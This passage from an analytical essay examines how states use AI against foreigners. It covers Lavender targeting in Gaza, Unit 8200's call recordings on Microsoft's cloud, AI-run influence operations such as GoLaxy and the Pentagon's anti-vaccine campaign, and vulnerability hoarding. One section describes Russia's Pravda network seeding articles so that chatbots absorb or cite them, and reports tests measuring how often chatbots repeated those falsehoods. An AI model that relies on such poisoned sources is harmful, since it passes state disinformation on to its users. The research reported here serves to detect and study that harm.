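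These changes support Albergotti's argument that software could help look for this kind of error, since engineers added features for it within about seven months. They also support Lewis's argument, because the features came only after the military had a strong reason to ask for them. There is no public evidence yet of how well the features work.

Maven still can't correct the military's authoritative databases. If one of them mislabels a building, the system can flag the label as doubtful, but only a person can change it. Pentagon officials also stress that human commanders continue to decide on every strike. The new warnings will therefore protect civilians only if commanders act on them, and in February commanders went ahead despite warnings about old intelligence.

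## Israel's Lavender system and its use of Microsoft's cloud

The strike on the school in Minab was probably a mistake, and an up-to-date record of the building might have prevented it. Israeli intelligence officers say that in Gaza, by contrast, the army decided in advance how many civilians it could kill for each target.

On 7 October 2023, Hamas-led militants attacked southern Israel, killed about 1,200 people and abducted 240. In the war that followed, the Israeli army reportedly used an AI system called Lavender to pick out members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. The main source is +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), a joint investigation with the Hebrew-language site Local Call. It relies on six unnamed intelligence officers who served in the war and worked with AI targeting. The army denies most of what they said.

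### How Lavender reportedly chose people

In earlier wars, the officers said, the army bombed people in their family homes only if they were senior commanders. Analysts first had to cross-check the evidence against each commander, find his address and establish when he was home, which they could do for a few dozen men. After 7 October, the army decided to target every member of Hamas's military wing in this way, whatever his rank, but Israel didn't know who most of the junior members were.

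Lavender supplied the names of suspected militants. Engineers trained it on data about known militants. It then looked for similarities between them and most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents, whom Israel already had under surveillance, and gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's main electronic surveillance unit, lists clues that such a program can use, such as being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing phones every few months.

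Officers chose the cut-off score above which a person became a target. The list grew and shrank as they moved the cut-off, and at its peak it had about 37,000 names. A senior officer said that on days when they ran short of targets, they attacked at a lower cut-off, which brought in police officers and civil defence workers. Another source said the training data had included employees of Gaza's Internal Security Ministry, whom he didn't consider militants.

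About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked several hundred of Lavender's names by hand and found 90% were right. The army then let officers act on the list without looking at the evidence behind each name. If the 10% error rate held for all 37,000 names, about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake. The true number could be higher, because a lower cut-off lets in weaker matches. The senior officer said most mistakes came from phones that a militant had passed on to a son, a brother or a stranger.

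The remaining human check couldn't catch that kind of error. The officer spent about 20 seconds on each name, listening to confirm that the voice on the phone was a man's, since the armed groups have no women in their ranks. At that speed, one person could check all 37,000 names in 26 eight-hour days.

Other software, including a program called "Where's Daddy?", alerted officers when a targeted man entered his family's home. The air force then bombed the house, usually at night. For junior militants it used unguided bombs, which brought the whole building down, because the army didn't want to use expensive bombs on people it considered unimportant.

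Two officers gave different limits, 15 and 20, on how many civilians the army could kill along with one junior militant. The senior officer said the limit was 15 in the first week, then dropped to five, which ruled out striking most houses when the whole family was home, and then rose again. The army several times accepted more than 100 civilian deaths in strikes on a senior commander, and in one case about 300. An American general who helped run the air war against Islamic State has said he needed special permission for a strike expected to kill 15 civilians, and that the limit for a low-level commander was typically zero.

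### The army's account

The Guardian published the army's full reply in *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024). The army calls Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence on militants, and denies that it is a list of people the army may attack. The army says that analysts must verify each target independently, and that commanders weigh the expected civilian harm of each strike, so there are no fixed limits for whole categories of target. It also blames Hamas for placing its fighters among civilians, and the magazine's sources partly agreed.

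The army's claim that it has no AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist" is hard to accept. In a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, the head of Unit 8200's AI centre described software that finds "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants, and said the unit had used it in 2021. He also stressed, as the army does now, that people make the final decisions.

The rest is harder to settle because the six officers are anonymous and their accounts don't fit together perfectly. One said that the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two, yet the permission to rely on Lavender reportedly came about two weeks into the war. In the officers' favour, several described strikes they had approved themselves, which people tend not to invent. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that nobody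 can fully check the claims unless the army opens its systems, but that the evidence points to speed rather than accuracy. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the army was using in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

### What the limits imply about the weight on outsiders

If the officers' account is right, perfect data would have spared the people Lavender marked by mistake, but not the families of the men it marked correctly. By that account, officers expected those families to die and had a limit on how many deaths were acceptable. Better software would not have prevented those deaths, because the system was doing what the army wanted.

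A government could set such a limit without any AI. Lavender made the list longer, since analysts working by hand could never have named tens of thousands of junior militants in a few weeks. The senior officer defended the software by saying he trusted a statistical method more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. That might justify letting a machine score the evidence, but it does not justify the limit, which people chose amid the same grief.

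If the army follows the decision rule, deploy if B − wH > 0, then the strikes it approves put an upper bound on the weight w. Let B be the number of Israeli lives the army expects to save by killing one junior militant, and H the number of civilians it expects to kill. Approving a strike with H = 20 implies that B − 20w > 0, so w must be below B/20. The table gives this bound for three guesses about B.

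| Israeli lives saved per junior militant killed | Limit of 5 civilians | Limit of 15 | Limit of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0.2 | 0.067 | 0.05 |
| **0.1** | 0.02 | 0.0067 | 0.005 |
| **0.03** | 0.006 | 0.002 | 0.0015 |

The bottom row assumes that leaving all 37,000 people alone would have led to one more attack as deadly as that of 7 October, or about 0.03 deaths per person left alone (1,200 ÷ 37,000). On that assumption, and with a limit of 20, an Israeli life counted for more than 600 times as much as a Palestinian civilian's.

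That figure is rough. Nobody outside the army knows what it thought killing a junior militant would achieve, and different assumptions about this change the weight by a factor of 30 within the table alone. The army also can't have planned to reach the limit of twenty deaths every time, since twenty for each of 37,000 names would come to 740,000, nearly a third of Gaza's population.

It's also doubtful that anyone worked out the limit carefully. It reportedly went from 15 to five and back up early in the war, and a considered view of what a life is worth wouldn't change that quickly. The officers described grief, constant shouting for more targets and a wish for revenge. The formula fails when people want revenge, because they may count some of the harm as a gain.

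The limits on civilian deaths also don't prove that the army was careless only with foreigners. +972 Magazine's *Bomb the area, gas the tunnels* reports that some strikes on senior commanders killed Israeli hostages, even though officers had raised concerns beforehand. The army may have risked its own citizens' lives because it put an extremely high value on killing commanders. But risking hostages' deaths is different from approving a number of civilian deaths, as the army did.

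The choice of bomb may be better evidence than the limit, because the militant dies either way and using it doesn't require guessing what his death was worth. According to three of the officers, the army used unguided bombs on junior targets to save the guided ones, and so accepted more dead neighbours in exchange for a larger stock of guided bombs. These were scarce, and the army feared a second war with Hezbollah in Lebanon, so saving them could have protected Israelis later. Still, one officer said the army stopped bombing junior militants mainly because it was wasting bombs, and others also mentioned American pressure. The army replies that the clear majority of its munitions were guided, while American intelligence put the unguided share at about 45% in late 2023.

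Even by the army's own standards, the bombing may have benefited Israel less than it seemed. The senior officer thought it had made Israelis safer for a while but less secure in the long run, because nearly every family in Gaza had now lost someone, which would make it easy for Hamas to recruit. He gave this as one of his reasons for talking to journalists.

### Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's servers

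Lavender needed surveillance data on almost everybody in Gaza, which takes a great deal of storage. In August 2025, +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, an investigation with Local Call and the Guardian, revealed that Unit 8200 had stored recordings of millions of Palestinian phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. Nobody has shown that Lavender used these recordings.

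The project began in late 2021, when Unit 8200's commander, Yossi Sariel, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. Until then, the unit could keep only the calls of tens of thousands of suspects on its own servers, but a separate area inside Azure would let it keep everyone's. Sources said the aim was to store "a million calls an hour". By July 2025, Microsoft's Dutch servers held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio, though it isn't clear how much of this belonged to Unit 8200.

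Several sources said the recordings had saved Israeli lives by exposing planned attacks. Three said officers also used the recordings to plan air strikes in Gaza, and that the recordings often served as a basis for arrests in the West Bank. One officer said that when the army wanted to arrest someone but lacked a good enough reason, it looked for an excuse in the recordings.

The arrests show why "outsider" is an awkward word for Palestinians in the occupied territories. Most fit the definition because they are neither nationals nor residents of Israel, and they can't vote in its elections. But Israel controls much of their lives, whereas the United States has no such control over a baker in Lyon. *Gaza*, a Human Rights Watch statement, treats Israel as an occupying power there, with a duty to respect Palestinians' privacy. The usual argument for protecting citizens more strictly from surveillance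 is that their government can arrest them. Israel can also arrest a Palestinian baker in Hebron, but he doesn't get those stricter protections.

### Why Microsoft acted, and what it could see

Microsoft had already reviewed its dealings with the Israeli military once. In May 2025, it described the relationship as an ordinary commercial one under its standard terms of use and said it had found no evidence that the army had used its technology to harm people in Gaza (Microsoft, 2025). *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict*, from the Institute for Human Rights and Business, suggests that this first review cleared the company partly because the best-informed employees disclosed the least.

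After the August reports, Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a second review. On 25 September 2025, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had found evidence for parts of the Guardian's reporting, including the storage in the Netherlands and the use of AI services. Microsoft therefore cut off certain cloud storage and AI services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Smith wrote in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company doesn't provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians in any country. This rule covers civilians outside the customer's own country, unlike the surveillance limits in the Pentagon's AI contracts.

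The Israeli army told +972 Magazine that it had never used Microsoft's help to store or process data, but Microsoft's own findings make that very hard to believe.

Several pressures pushed the company to act. Employees had protested for more than a year, one of them by interrupting Nadella's speech, and 60 investors with $80 million in shares had demanded better oversight. According to IHRB, Microsoft was most alarmed that the servers were in Europe, where EU law applied. Israel's Justice Ministry had warned in 2022 that foreign laws on human rights in supply chains might lead courts to restrict services to Israel, but Unit 8200 went ahead anyway.

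None of these pressures would have been enough without leaks. Microsoft did not open the ministry's files in either the review or the later work by Covington, because it promises all its customers privacy. It looked at its own accounts, emails and other business records instead. Smith acknowledged that the Guardian's sources had information Microsoft could not access. The promise is justified, because a cloud company that read its customers' files would endanger every hospital and bank that used it. But it also prevents the supplier from learning whose voices are on a customer's recordings, even though it can see how much the customer stores.

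The Guardian's *'A million calls an hour'* cites documents suggesting that Microsoft engineers understood that Unit 8200 would store raw intelligence, including audio. Some of Microsoft's staff in Israel had served in the unit. Microsoft has said that Nadella and other senior executives were unaware of the intercepted calls. *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures after inquiry* (Davies and Abraham, 2026) reports that the inquiry examined how employees in Tel Aviv had felt torn between the company and the army. The head of Microsoft's Israeli business and several other managers left in 2026.

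Microsoft closed the inquiry in June 2026. Its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* announces stricter checks before national security contracts, a closer look at employees with foreign security clearances, and a way for staff to report concerns anonymously. These steps address the right weakness, because the engineers who work with the customer are the people most likely to notice misuse. They don't let Microsoft see any more of what its customers store, and The Decoder points out that nobody examined the contents of the military data.

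### How easily Israel could change supplier

Unit 8200 appears to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the first report, about seven weeks before Microsoft cut off the unit's access. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to move them to Amazon's cloud, according to Guardian reporting reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Neither Amazon nor the army commented. The army already kept other data with Amazon. One source said that buying its own servers would have been cheaper than using Microsoft's, but others thought there was too much data for military servers alone.

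The move may not have been complete. In October 2026, The Yeshiva World's *EVIDENCE AT RISK* described a filing in the American prosecution of Mahmoud al-Muhtadi, a man from Gaza accused of taking part in the 7 October attack. Israel's security service, the Shin Bet, had given the FBI six recordings of his calls from that day. The Shin Bet now says it hasn't been able to reach the originals since September 2025, because Microsoft blocked access. Earlier reports said Unit 8200 had made extra backups. If the filing is right, Microsoft's decision harmed Israel, but it also complicated a prosecution that few critics of mass surveillance would want to obstruct. The court hasn't decided whether prosecutors can use the copies.

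Microsoft still sells software, cloud storage and AI services, including translation, to Israel's defence ministry, and helps protect the country from cyberattacks. It withdrew from one project, which the customer could continue with another supplier. The withdrawal would help the people being recorded only if Amazon and every other large supplier also refused the work, or if moving it became so expensive that the army recorded fewer people.

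A foreign supplier is still a better check than a domestic one. An Israeli company with its servers in Israel would have had little to fear from European law or protests in Seattle. Microsoft might also be less willing to cut off its own government, with which it has already agreed to "lawful operational use" on classified networks. Governments that saw what happened to Unit 8200 have a new reason to build their own clouds, which would remove even this check.

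Storing the calls in Europe may also have given Palestinians a legal opening they would otherwise have lacked. In December 2026, Sputnik Arabic's *إعلام* (2026), a Russian state media report citing Western outlets, said human rights activists had filed a formal complaint against Microsoft over its handling of West Bank residents' personal data in the Netherlands. Such a complaint might lead to a penalty for Microsoft, but it would probably not reach recordings that left the Netherlands in August 2025.

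## AI influence operations aimed at foreign publics

A state that has gathered data about foreigners may also want to run an influence operation, which is a covert or deceptive effort to change what a foreign public believes or does. The US military ran one of the most dangerous on record before ChatGPT existed, using soldiers, contractors and fake social media accounts.

### The American campaign against Chinese vaccines

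In 2020, China offered poorer countries masks, ventilators and, later, vaccines, while the United States planned to vaccinate Americans first. Chinese officials also suggested, without evidence, that an American service member had brought the coronavirus to Wuhan. US commanders feared they were losing influence in Southeast Asia, so the military's psychological operations centre in Tampa, Florida, began a secret campaign to discredit China's aid.

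Reuters revealed the campaign in June 2024 in an investigation that Interaksyon republished as *Pentagon ran secret anti-vax campaign to undermine China during pandemic* (2024). Reporters found at least 300 accounts on Twitter (now X) that matched former officials' descriptions of the operation. The accounts posed as Filipinos and warned readers in Tagalog not to trust Chinese masks, test kits or vaccines. In Central Asia and the Middle East, accounts run from Tampa told Muslims that the Chinese vaccine contained pork gelatin. Its maker, Sinovac, says it contained no pork, and many religious authorities held that Muslims could take it even if it did.

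The campaign aimed to damage China's reputation, but it put people at risk in the Philippines, a U.S. ally. "We were looking at how we could drag China through the mud," a senior officer told Reuters, adding that nobody was considering public health. That amounts to giving almost no weight to the welfare of outsiders. At least six senior State Department officials objected. They could probably have stopped the campaign in earlier years, but a secret 2019 order let commanders bypass them. The Biden White House ordered the campaign to end in spring 2021, when Filipinos had just begun to receive Sinovac.

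Sinovac remained the main vaccine in the Philippines for about a year. In June 2021, only 2.1 million of the country's 114 million people were fully vaccinated, and President Rodrigo Duterte threatened to jail anyone who refused vaccination. By 2024, COVID had killed almost 67,000 Filipinos.

Nobody can say how many of those deaths the campaign caused, if any. The fake accounts together had tens of thousands of followers, but Reuters couldn't determine how many people saw the posts. Filipinos had other reasons to hesitate about vaccination. In 2015, the Philippines ranked among the ten countries most confident in vaccines. Two years later, the maker of a new dengue vaccine announced that it could make later dengue infections worse in some of the people who received it, and many schoolchildren already had. Vaccination rates then fell sharply, according to *Medical knowledge, political tension,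 and social relevance*, a study of Philippine television. *COVID-19 vaccine brand hesitancy and other challenges to vaccination in the Philippines* describes access and distribution as a bigger obstacle than hesitancy.

In the United States, county-level data suggest that antivaccine tweets reduced vaccination in 2021, so the Pentagon's posts plausibly had some effect in the Philippines. Suppose they deterred one in a thousand of the 70 million people the Philippine government wanted to vaccinate, or 70,000 people. At the country's average risk of dying of COVID, about 1 in 1,700, some 40 of them would have died, as many as in a badly mistaken air strike. An effect that small would be impossible to detect in national statistics.

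The Pentagon at first defended the campaign. It later told the Philippine government that it had made "some missteps" and that the messages were "misaligned with our priorities", according to a document described in another Reuters story, *U.S. told Philippines it made ‘missteps’ in secret anti-vax propaganda effort* (Interaksyon, 2024). But a spokesman also denied that the military was responsible for the posts Reuters had cited, and wouldn't say whether contractors were. At a hearing in Manila, Senator Imee Marcos asked whether the Philippines had any legal recourse. The answer depends partly on the rule against intervention in other states.

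### What AI changes at each step

AI can do much of the work that the centre in Tampa paid people to do. The first step is to choose an audience. Analysts can follow perhaps a few hundred accounts, but software can read millions of public posts and sort the people who wrote them by opinion and influence.

Influence operations can use a language model to turn one message into fifty versions that share no sentence, which makes it harder for a platform to detect copying. The model can also write in the audience's own language. *Outsourcing Influence* (Ohlberg 2026), a report for the German Marshall Fund, explains that Chinese propaganda firms have been short of people with good foreign languages and that generative AI may relieve the shortage. *China's Disinformation Operations in Taiwan Are Changing with AI* (Jao 2026) describes an article on a Chinese content farm that briefly included part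 of the prompt used to produce it. The prompt asked for a rewrite in Traditional Chinese for a Taiwanese audience, in no more than 500 words. Someone deleted the line within two minutes, but it stayed in the editing history.

An influence operation also needs personas to send its messages. A persona is an invented person with a name, a face and a history of posts, and keeping one believable takes daily work. A model can do that work for thousands of personas at once. It can also answer strangers' replies, so a persona can argue with a doubter, whereas an older bot would have repeated its slogan.

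### What GoLaxy planned and what it did

In April 2025, Brett Goldstein, a former Pentagon official at Vanderbilt University, opened a link from a colleague and found 399 pages of internal documents from a Beijing company called GoLaxy. He first thought they were spam, according to The Record's *The GoLaxy papers*. An employee unhappy about pay and working conditions had apparently leaked them. Goldstein and Brett Benson, a political scientist who reads Chinese, published them through the university as *The GoLaxy Documents*.

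A state research institute within the Chinese Academy of Sciences founded GoLaxy in 2010. The files include a script for presenting GoLaxy's "smart propaganda system", GoPro, to leaders of the academy. In the script, the developers describe collecting political news from 8 million sources, finding the people behind a controversy, drafting replies with AI and posting them through fake accounts. They also report that government bodies, including the Ministry of State Security and military intelligence, had already used parts of the system. The table compares the plans with the evidence of use.

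| Step | What the files describe | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|
| **Profiling** | Picking out some 3,000 participants and 100 opinion leaders from 180,000 Hong Kong Twitter users | Good: the company had profiles of more than 5,000 Taiwanese accounts and 117 members of the US Congress |
| **Writing** | Software that continues a text or rewrites it in several versions | Unclear: the files don't establish whether GoPro generated and spread propaganda automatically |
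| **Running personas** | Several hundred humanlike accounts on Twitter, Facebook and Telegram | Some: fake Facebook accounts spread Elon Musk's praise of China's COVID policy |
| **Adapting to replies** | Personas that adjust to the person they are talking to | None: the files contain no examples of such conversations |

Goldstein and Benson drew a stronger conclusion in a New York Times essay, reprinted in The Salt Lake Tribune as *The era of A.I. propaganda has arrived, and America must act* (2025). They called AI propaganda "operational" and wrote that GoLaxy had deployed its technology in Hong Kong and Taiwan. GoLaxy denies this and also denies building a bot network. That denial is hard to believe, given the files and the fact that the company began removing references to its government work from its website after reporters contacted it. But the script was a pitch to superiors for more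 support, so its writers had a strong incentive to exaggerate. Even they called the system only "the first step" of a long march and admitted that it fell short of what the state needed.

The New York Times' *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (2025) reports that most of the GoLaxy documents that carry dates are from 2020, 2022 and 2023. GoLaxy's public platform has since adopted a model from DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, but the documents are too old to show how GoLaxy has used it. In Hong Kong, GoLaxy pushed messages that played down opposition to the 2020 national security law. Before Taiwan's 2024 election, it recommended messages to exploit divisions among voters, but it isn't clear who sent them, if anyone did. The article reports no sign of a campaign in the United States.

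Ohlberg places GoLaxy in a large industry that developed to manage opinion inside China. Thousands of government offices, hospitals and universities pay firms to watch for online criticism and steer the discussion. Most of the firms' systems still depend on human commentators, and fully autonomous ones seem to be mainly in testing. The firms' systems may work less well abroad, because Chinese officials can delete a critic's post on Chinese platforms but usually not on Facebook.

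More recent evidence comes from Taiwan's local elections in November 2026. Benson's team and Doublethink Lab, a Taiwanese non-profit, used language patterns to look for artificial accounts. Webindia123's *US report flags China's use of AI personas in Taiwan's local elections* (2026) summarises the findings. Some accounts posted about food, animals and celebrities before they turned to politics. Others posted provocative AI-generated images on Instagram for months, then moved to political messages on Threads as the vote approached. Some seemed to support the governing party while spreading its opponents' arguments. Many combined AI images with text written by people, and some posted during office hours. The researchers did not find the individually tailored messages that GoLaxy had explored.

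### What AI companies have caught, and what democracies have bought

AI companies can see operations that outside researchers can't, because the operators type their plans into the companies' products. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) reports that the company banned a user linked to Chinese law enforcement. The user had asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, and the model refused. The user later asked it to edit status reports, which suggested that the police had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. Much as with Unit 8200's recordings, the state had alternatives, so one supplier's refusal didn't stop it.

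The reports described "cyber special operations" with hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and AI models running on the operators' own computers. The scale is uncertain because officials boast in status reports, but OpenAI found online activity that matched some of the tactics. Several of these tactics don't require persuading anyone. Operators filed false complaints to get dissidents' accounts suspended, forged documents, and impersonated American officials to intimidate critics abroad. Detailed information about one exile may be more useful for these purposes than a large audience.

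OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts, probably from China, whose operators invented Americans and Chinese immigrants to promote criticism of the United States. They also used ChatGPT to write code for logging in to several platforms automatically. Some of the material was about American debates over AI and data centres. OpenAI needs data centres, so it has a commercial interest in showing that some of the opposition is foreign, though that doesn't make the finding false. In August, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) announced that the company had banned accounts promoting the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" based in Israel.

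Democracies buy these services too. In its audit of the vaccine campaign, the Pentagon criticised the main contractor, General Dynamics IT, for doing too little to hide the fake accounts' origins. The company won a $493 million contract in February 2024 to continue providing clandestine influence services. Reuters doesn't say whether the contract covers AI. Lawfare, an American publication on national security law, reports that two Pentagon-linked news sites, Al-Fassel and Pishtaz News, launched in 2023 with vaguer disclosures than earlier sites, and that at least one used an AI-generated newscaster on Instagram.

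The Intercept reported in 2025 that US Special Operations Command had put AI for influence operations on a list of technology it hoped to acquire. Politsturm, a partisan website hostile to the Pentagon, describes software that would profile people who challenge official messages and then argue with them online, with little human oversight. The list is weak evidence that the military bought such a system, and no contract for one has become public.

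The best-documented purchase by another democracy is Israel's. In June 2024, the New York Times reported that Israel's Ministry of Diaspora Affairs had paid about $2 million to Stoic, a Tel Aviv marketing firm, for a campaign to win American support for the war in Gaza. Stoic used ChatGPT to write posts, many addressed to members of Congress, for accounts posing as Americans. The ministry denied involvement. OpenAI and Meta removed the accounts and found that they had attracted little genuine interest.

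### Russia's Pravda network and the chatbots

The Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites, copies articles from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin channels and republishes them in dozens of languages. The American Sunlight Project, a non-profit that studies disinformation, estimated in 2025 that the network published at least 3.6 million articles a year. Few people visit the sites, so researchers suspect that the network wants chatbots to absorb its articles in training or find them when they search the web.

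NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and sells its data to AI firms, tested this in March 2025. It took 15 false claims that the network had spread and put each to ten leading chatbots in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request from someone trying to spread it. The chatbots repeated the false claim in 33% of their 450 answers, debunked it in 48% and gave no useful answer in 18%. Fifty-six answers, or about 12%, linked to the network's articles.

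Maxim Alyukov and three colleagues tested four chatbots for *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), published in a Harvard journal on misinformation. They found that 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Pravda sites, usually with a warning that the source was disputed. These references appeared mainly when a question was so specific that few reliable outlets had covered the subject, a gap researchers call a data void.

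The two tests found links to the network almost equally often but differed greatly in how often the chatbots repeated the falsehood. NewsGuard's choice of questions probably explains much of that difference. A third of its questions were written as if by a propagandist, and another third assumed the falsehood was true. An ordinary user would get a false answer much less than 33% of the time. NewsGuard's figure also can't show that the network caused the errors, because other Russian outlets had published many of the same claims.

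Alyukov and colleagues' explanation is more convincing, but even if it is right, the network's operator can still invent a claim that no journalist has checked yet and be the only source on it for a few days. Such gaps in coverage are probably more common in languages with few reporters. AI companies have since replaced all the chatbots in both tests, so neither figure describes current ones.

### Persuasion in experiments and reach in practice

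Experiments leave little doubt that AI can write persuasive propaganda. *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024), by Josh Goldstein of Georgetown University and colleagues, compared articles from real foreign propaganda campaigns with articles on the same subjects by GPT-3, a model from 2020. In a survey of more than 8,000 Americans, 24% agreed with the propaganda's main claims without reading an article, compared with 47% after reading the original propaganda and 44% after reading GPT-3's version.

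AI models can also persuade people through conversation. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 models discuss politics with nearly 77,000 British adults. Training a model to persuade made it up to about 50% more persuasive, and the more persuasive models tended to be less accurate. Tailoring arguments to personal information increased persuasion by less than one percentage point. If that holds outside the experiment, GoLaxy's psychological profiles would be more useful for finding targets than for persuading them.

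But the participants in these experiments had agreed to read or talk. A rough formula shows why that matters:

people persuaded = people who pay attention × share of them who change their minds

Reading propaganda articles written by GPT-3 raised agreement with their claims by about 19 percentage points. Even if propaganda worked that well on social media, a post with 200 attentive readers would persuade only about 38 people. The effect there is probably much smaller, since most people scroll past and anyone who stops will also see opposing views.

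Many operations reach fewer than 200 readers. In 2024, a large Chinese network used AI-generated newsreaders to spread a "secret history" smearing Taiwan's outgoing president, and Google found almost no engagement from real users, according to Jao. Gregory Eady and colleagues studied an earlier campaign run by humans, the Russian Twitter accounts active in the 2016 American election, and found that 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposure. They found no meaningful link between exposure and changes in attitudes or votes.

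OpenAI's February report describes a Russian operation that posted comments ChatGPT had written in a single batch. Some received tens of thousands of views, while others received almost none. The difference seems to have come from the popularity of the accounts that posted them, so the operators still needed an audience even though AI had made the writing nearly free.

The accounts in Taiwan that spend months posting about food and animals are more worrying than a flood of articles because they build the audience that earlier operations lacked. With AI, running them for that long takes little effort. The evidence so far doesn't establish that these accounts changed votes, but a few hundred votes can decide a local election, and no survey would detect a shift that small.

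### Damage to trust that everyone relies on

An influence operation can do harm without persuading anyone of its message. Experts interviewed for *Tackling doubt and distrust* (Chew, 2026), a Straits Times report on Taiwan's elections, warned that disinformation can erode trust in democracy even if it doesn't directly affect how people vote. Real supporters also become easier to dismiss once voters know that fake ones exist. In October, a Taiwanese politician insinuated that people who supported a rival's candidate online were paid propagandists.

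Politicians can use the doubt that fakes create against genuine evidence, a benefit researchers call the liar's dividend. President Trump did this with the images of American missile fragments from the school in Minab. The families there, who gain nothing from better fakes, now have to prove that their photographs are real.

Trust in health advice is even easier to damage, because people who doubt one vaccine often begin to doubt others. The Central Intelligence Agency used a fake hepatitis vaccination programme as cover while hunting for Osama bin Laden in Pakistan. When the deception came out, Pakistanis turned against an unrelated polio campaign and some attacked its health workers. This contributed to the return of polio among children who had no connection with bin Laden or the agency.

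A state that spreads a false health scare gets all of the propaganda benefit but bears only a small part of the resulting loss of trust. Its rivals face the same incentive. In 2020, China spread falsehoods about the origin of COVID-19 and the United States spread falsehoods about the vaccine. People in third countries had to decide which health advice to believe.

A defender of influence operations could argue that democracies can't let their rivals run them unopposed, and that some covert messages are true and useful, such as warnings about a terrorist group's recruiters. The Pentagon made the first argument about the Philippines, but it could have answered China openly. American vaccines proved more effective than Sinovac's, and US officials could have published the comparison under their own names while offering Filipinos some doses. One officer admitted to Reuters that the United States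 had done a poor job of sharing vaccines, so what remained was to "throw shade on China's".

Some of the damage falls on the United States itself. The vaccine campaign may have made Filipinos warier of the American vaccines that reached them later, and Greg Treverton, a former chairman of the US National Intelligence Council, told Reuters that it was in America's interest to get as many people vaccinated as possible. According to Lawfare, the Pentagon later reviewed online operations partly out of concern that fake personas would damage American credibility even when their messages were true. The New York Times reports that the Trump administration has dismantled the teams at the State Department, the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency that warned Americans about foreign campaigns. Americans are therefore more exposed to the methods their own military has used abroad.

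## Security flaws and advanced AI models kept for one country

A cyberweapon that an American agency built has also harmed Americans and their allies. For years, the National Security Agency knew of a flaw in Microsoft Windows and kept it secret so that its own hackers could use it. In 2026, the US government had to decide what to do about AI models that find thousands of such flaws, and for a few weeks it barred foreigners from using two of them.

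### EternalBlue and the attacks of 2017

The NSA's tool, called EternalBlue, attacked the part of Windows that lets computers share files over a network. It could take over a machine without anyone clicking on a link, which made it well suited to spying but also meant that a program built around it could spread by itself. In early 2017, the NSA apparently learned that someone had stolen EternalBlue and warned Microsoft, which released a patch in March. In April, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool online.

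On 12 May, a program called WannaCry used EternalBlue to infect more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, locking people's files and demanding a ransom. The American and British governments later blamed North Korea. In June, Russian military hackers combined EternalBlue with other techniques in NotPetya, an attack on Ukraine that wiped computers around the world, including those of the Danish shipping company Maersk and the American drug maker Merck. The White House estimated the damage at about $10 billion.

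WannaCry disrupted at least 81 of the 236 National Health Service trusts in England and nearly 600 family doctors' practices, according to Britain's National Audit Office. The health service cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments, and the health department later put the total cost at £92 million. Britain is one of America's closest intelligence partners, so British patients may also have benefited from the spying that EternalBlue made possible.

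The attackers deserve most of the blame, and the hospitals could have installed a patch released two months earlier. But the NSA had reportedly used the tool for more than five years. If it had told Microsoft about the flaw at the start, nearly every computer would have had the patch long before anyone stole the tool.

### Whose interests count when an agency finds a flaw

Six months after WannaCry, the White House published a 14-page charter for the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, which the government uses to decide whether to disclose a software flaw (Henderson, 2017, *Post-WannaCry, White House Clarifies Approach to Vulnerability Disclosure*). Officials from several departments debate whether to tell the software's maker, so that it can fix the flaw, or to keep the flaw secret for spying, police work or military operations.

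The White House named four groups of interests, or "equities", that these officials weigh: defence against attacks, intelligence and law enforcement, commerce, and international partnerships. Foreigners are considered mainly in the last group, where the charter has officials consider how American relationships abroad would be affected if others learned that Washington had known about the flaw. Harm to a British patient, for example, counts to the extent that it would anger the British government. Foreigners also benefit whenever officials disclose a flaw to protect Americans, because everyone gets the same patch.

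Rob Joyce, then the White House cybersecurity coordinator, said that the government disclosed about 90% of the flaws it acquired and that a decision to keep one was "not a lifetime waiver", according to FCW's *White House goes public with bug disclosure policy* (2017). That percentage offers limited reassurance because agencies have most reason to keep flaws that work silently on widely used software, and those flaws are also the most dangerous if stolen. A few flaws can be enough for a serious attack, as with EternalBlue, which exploited only a handful of related bugs.

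Suppose a flaw is worth $100 million a year to American intelligence, and would cause $10 billion in damage if an attacker obtained it, a tenth of it in the United States. If there is a 5% chance each year that someone steals or rediscovers the flaw, the expected damage is $500 million a year, of which $50 million falls on Americans. A government that ignored damage to foreigners would keep the flaw, but it would disclose it if it gave each dollar of that damage more than about 0.11 times the weight of a dollar of damage to Americans.

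### What changes when AI finds the flaws

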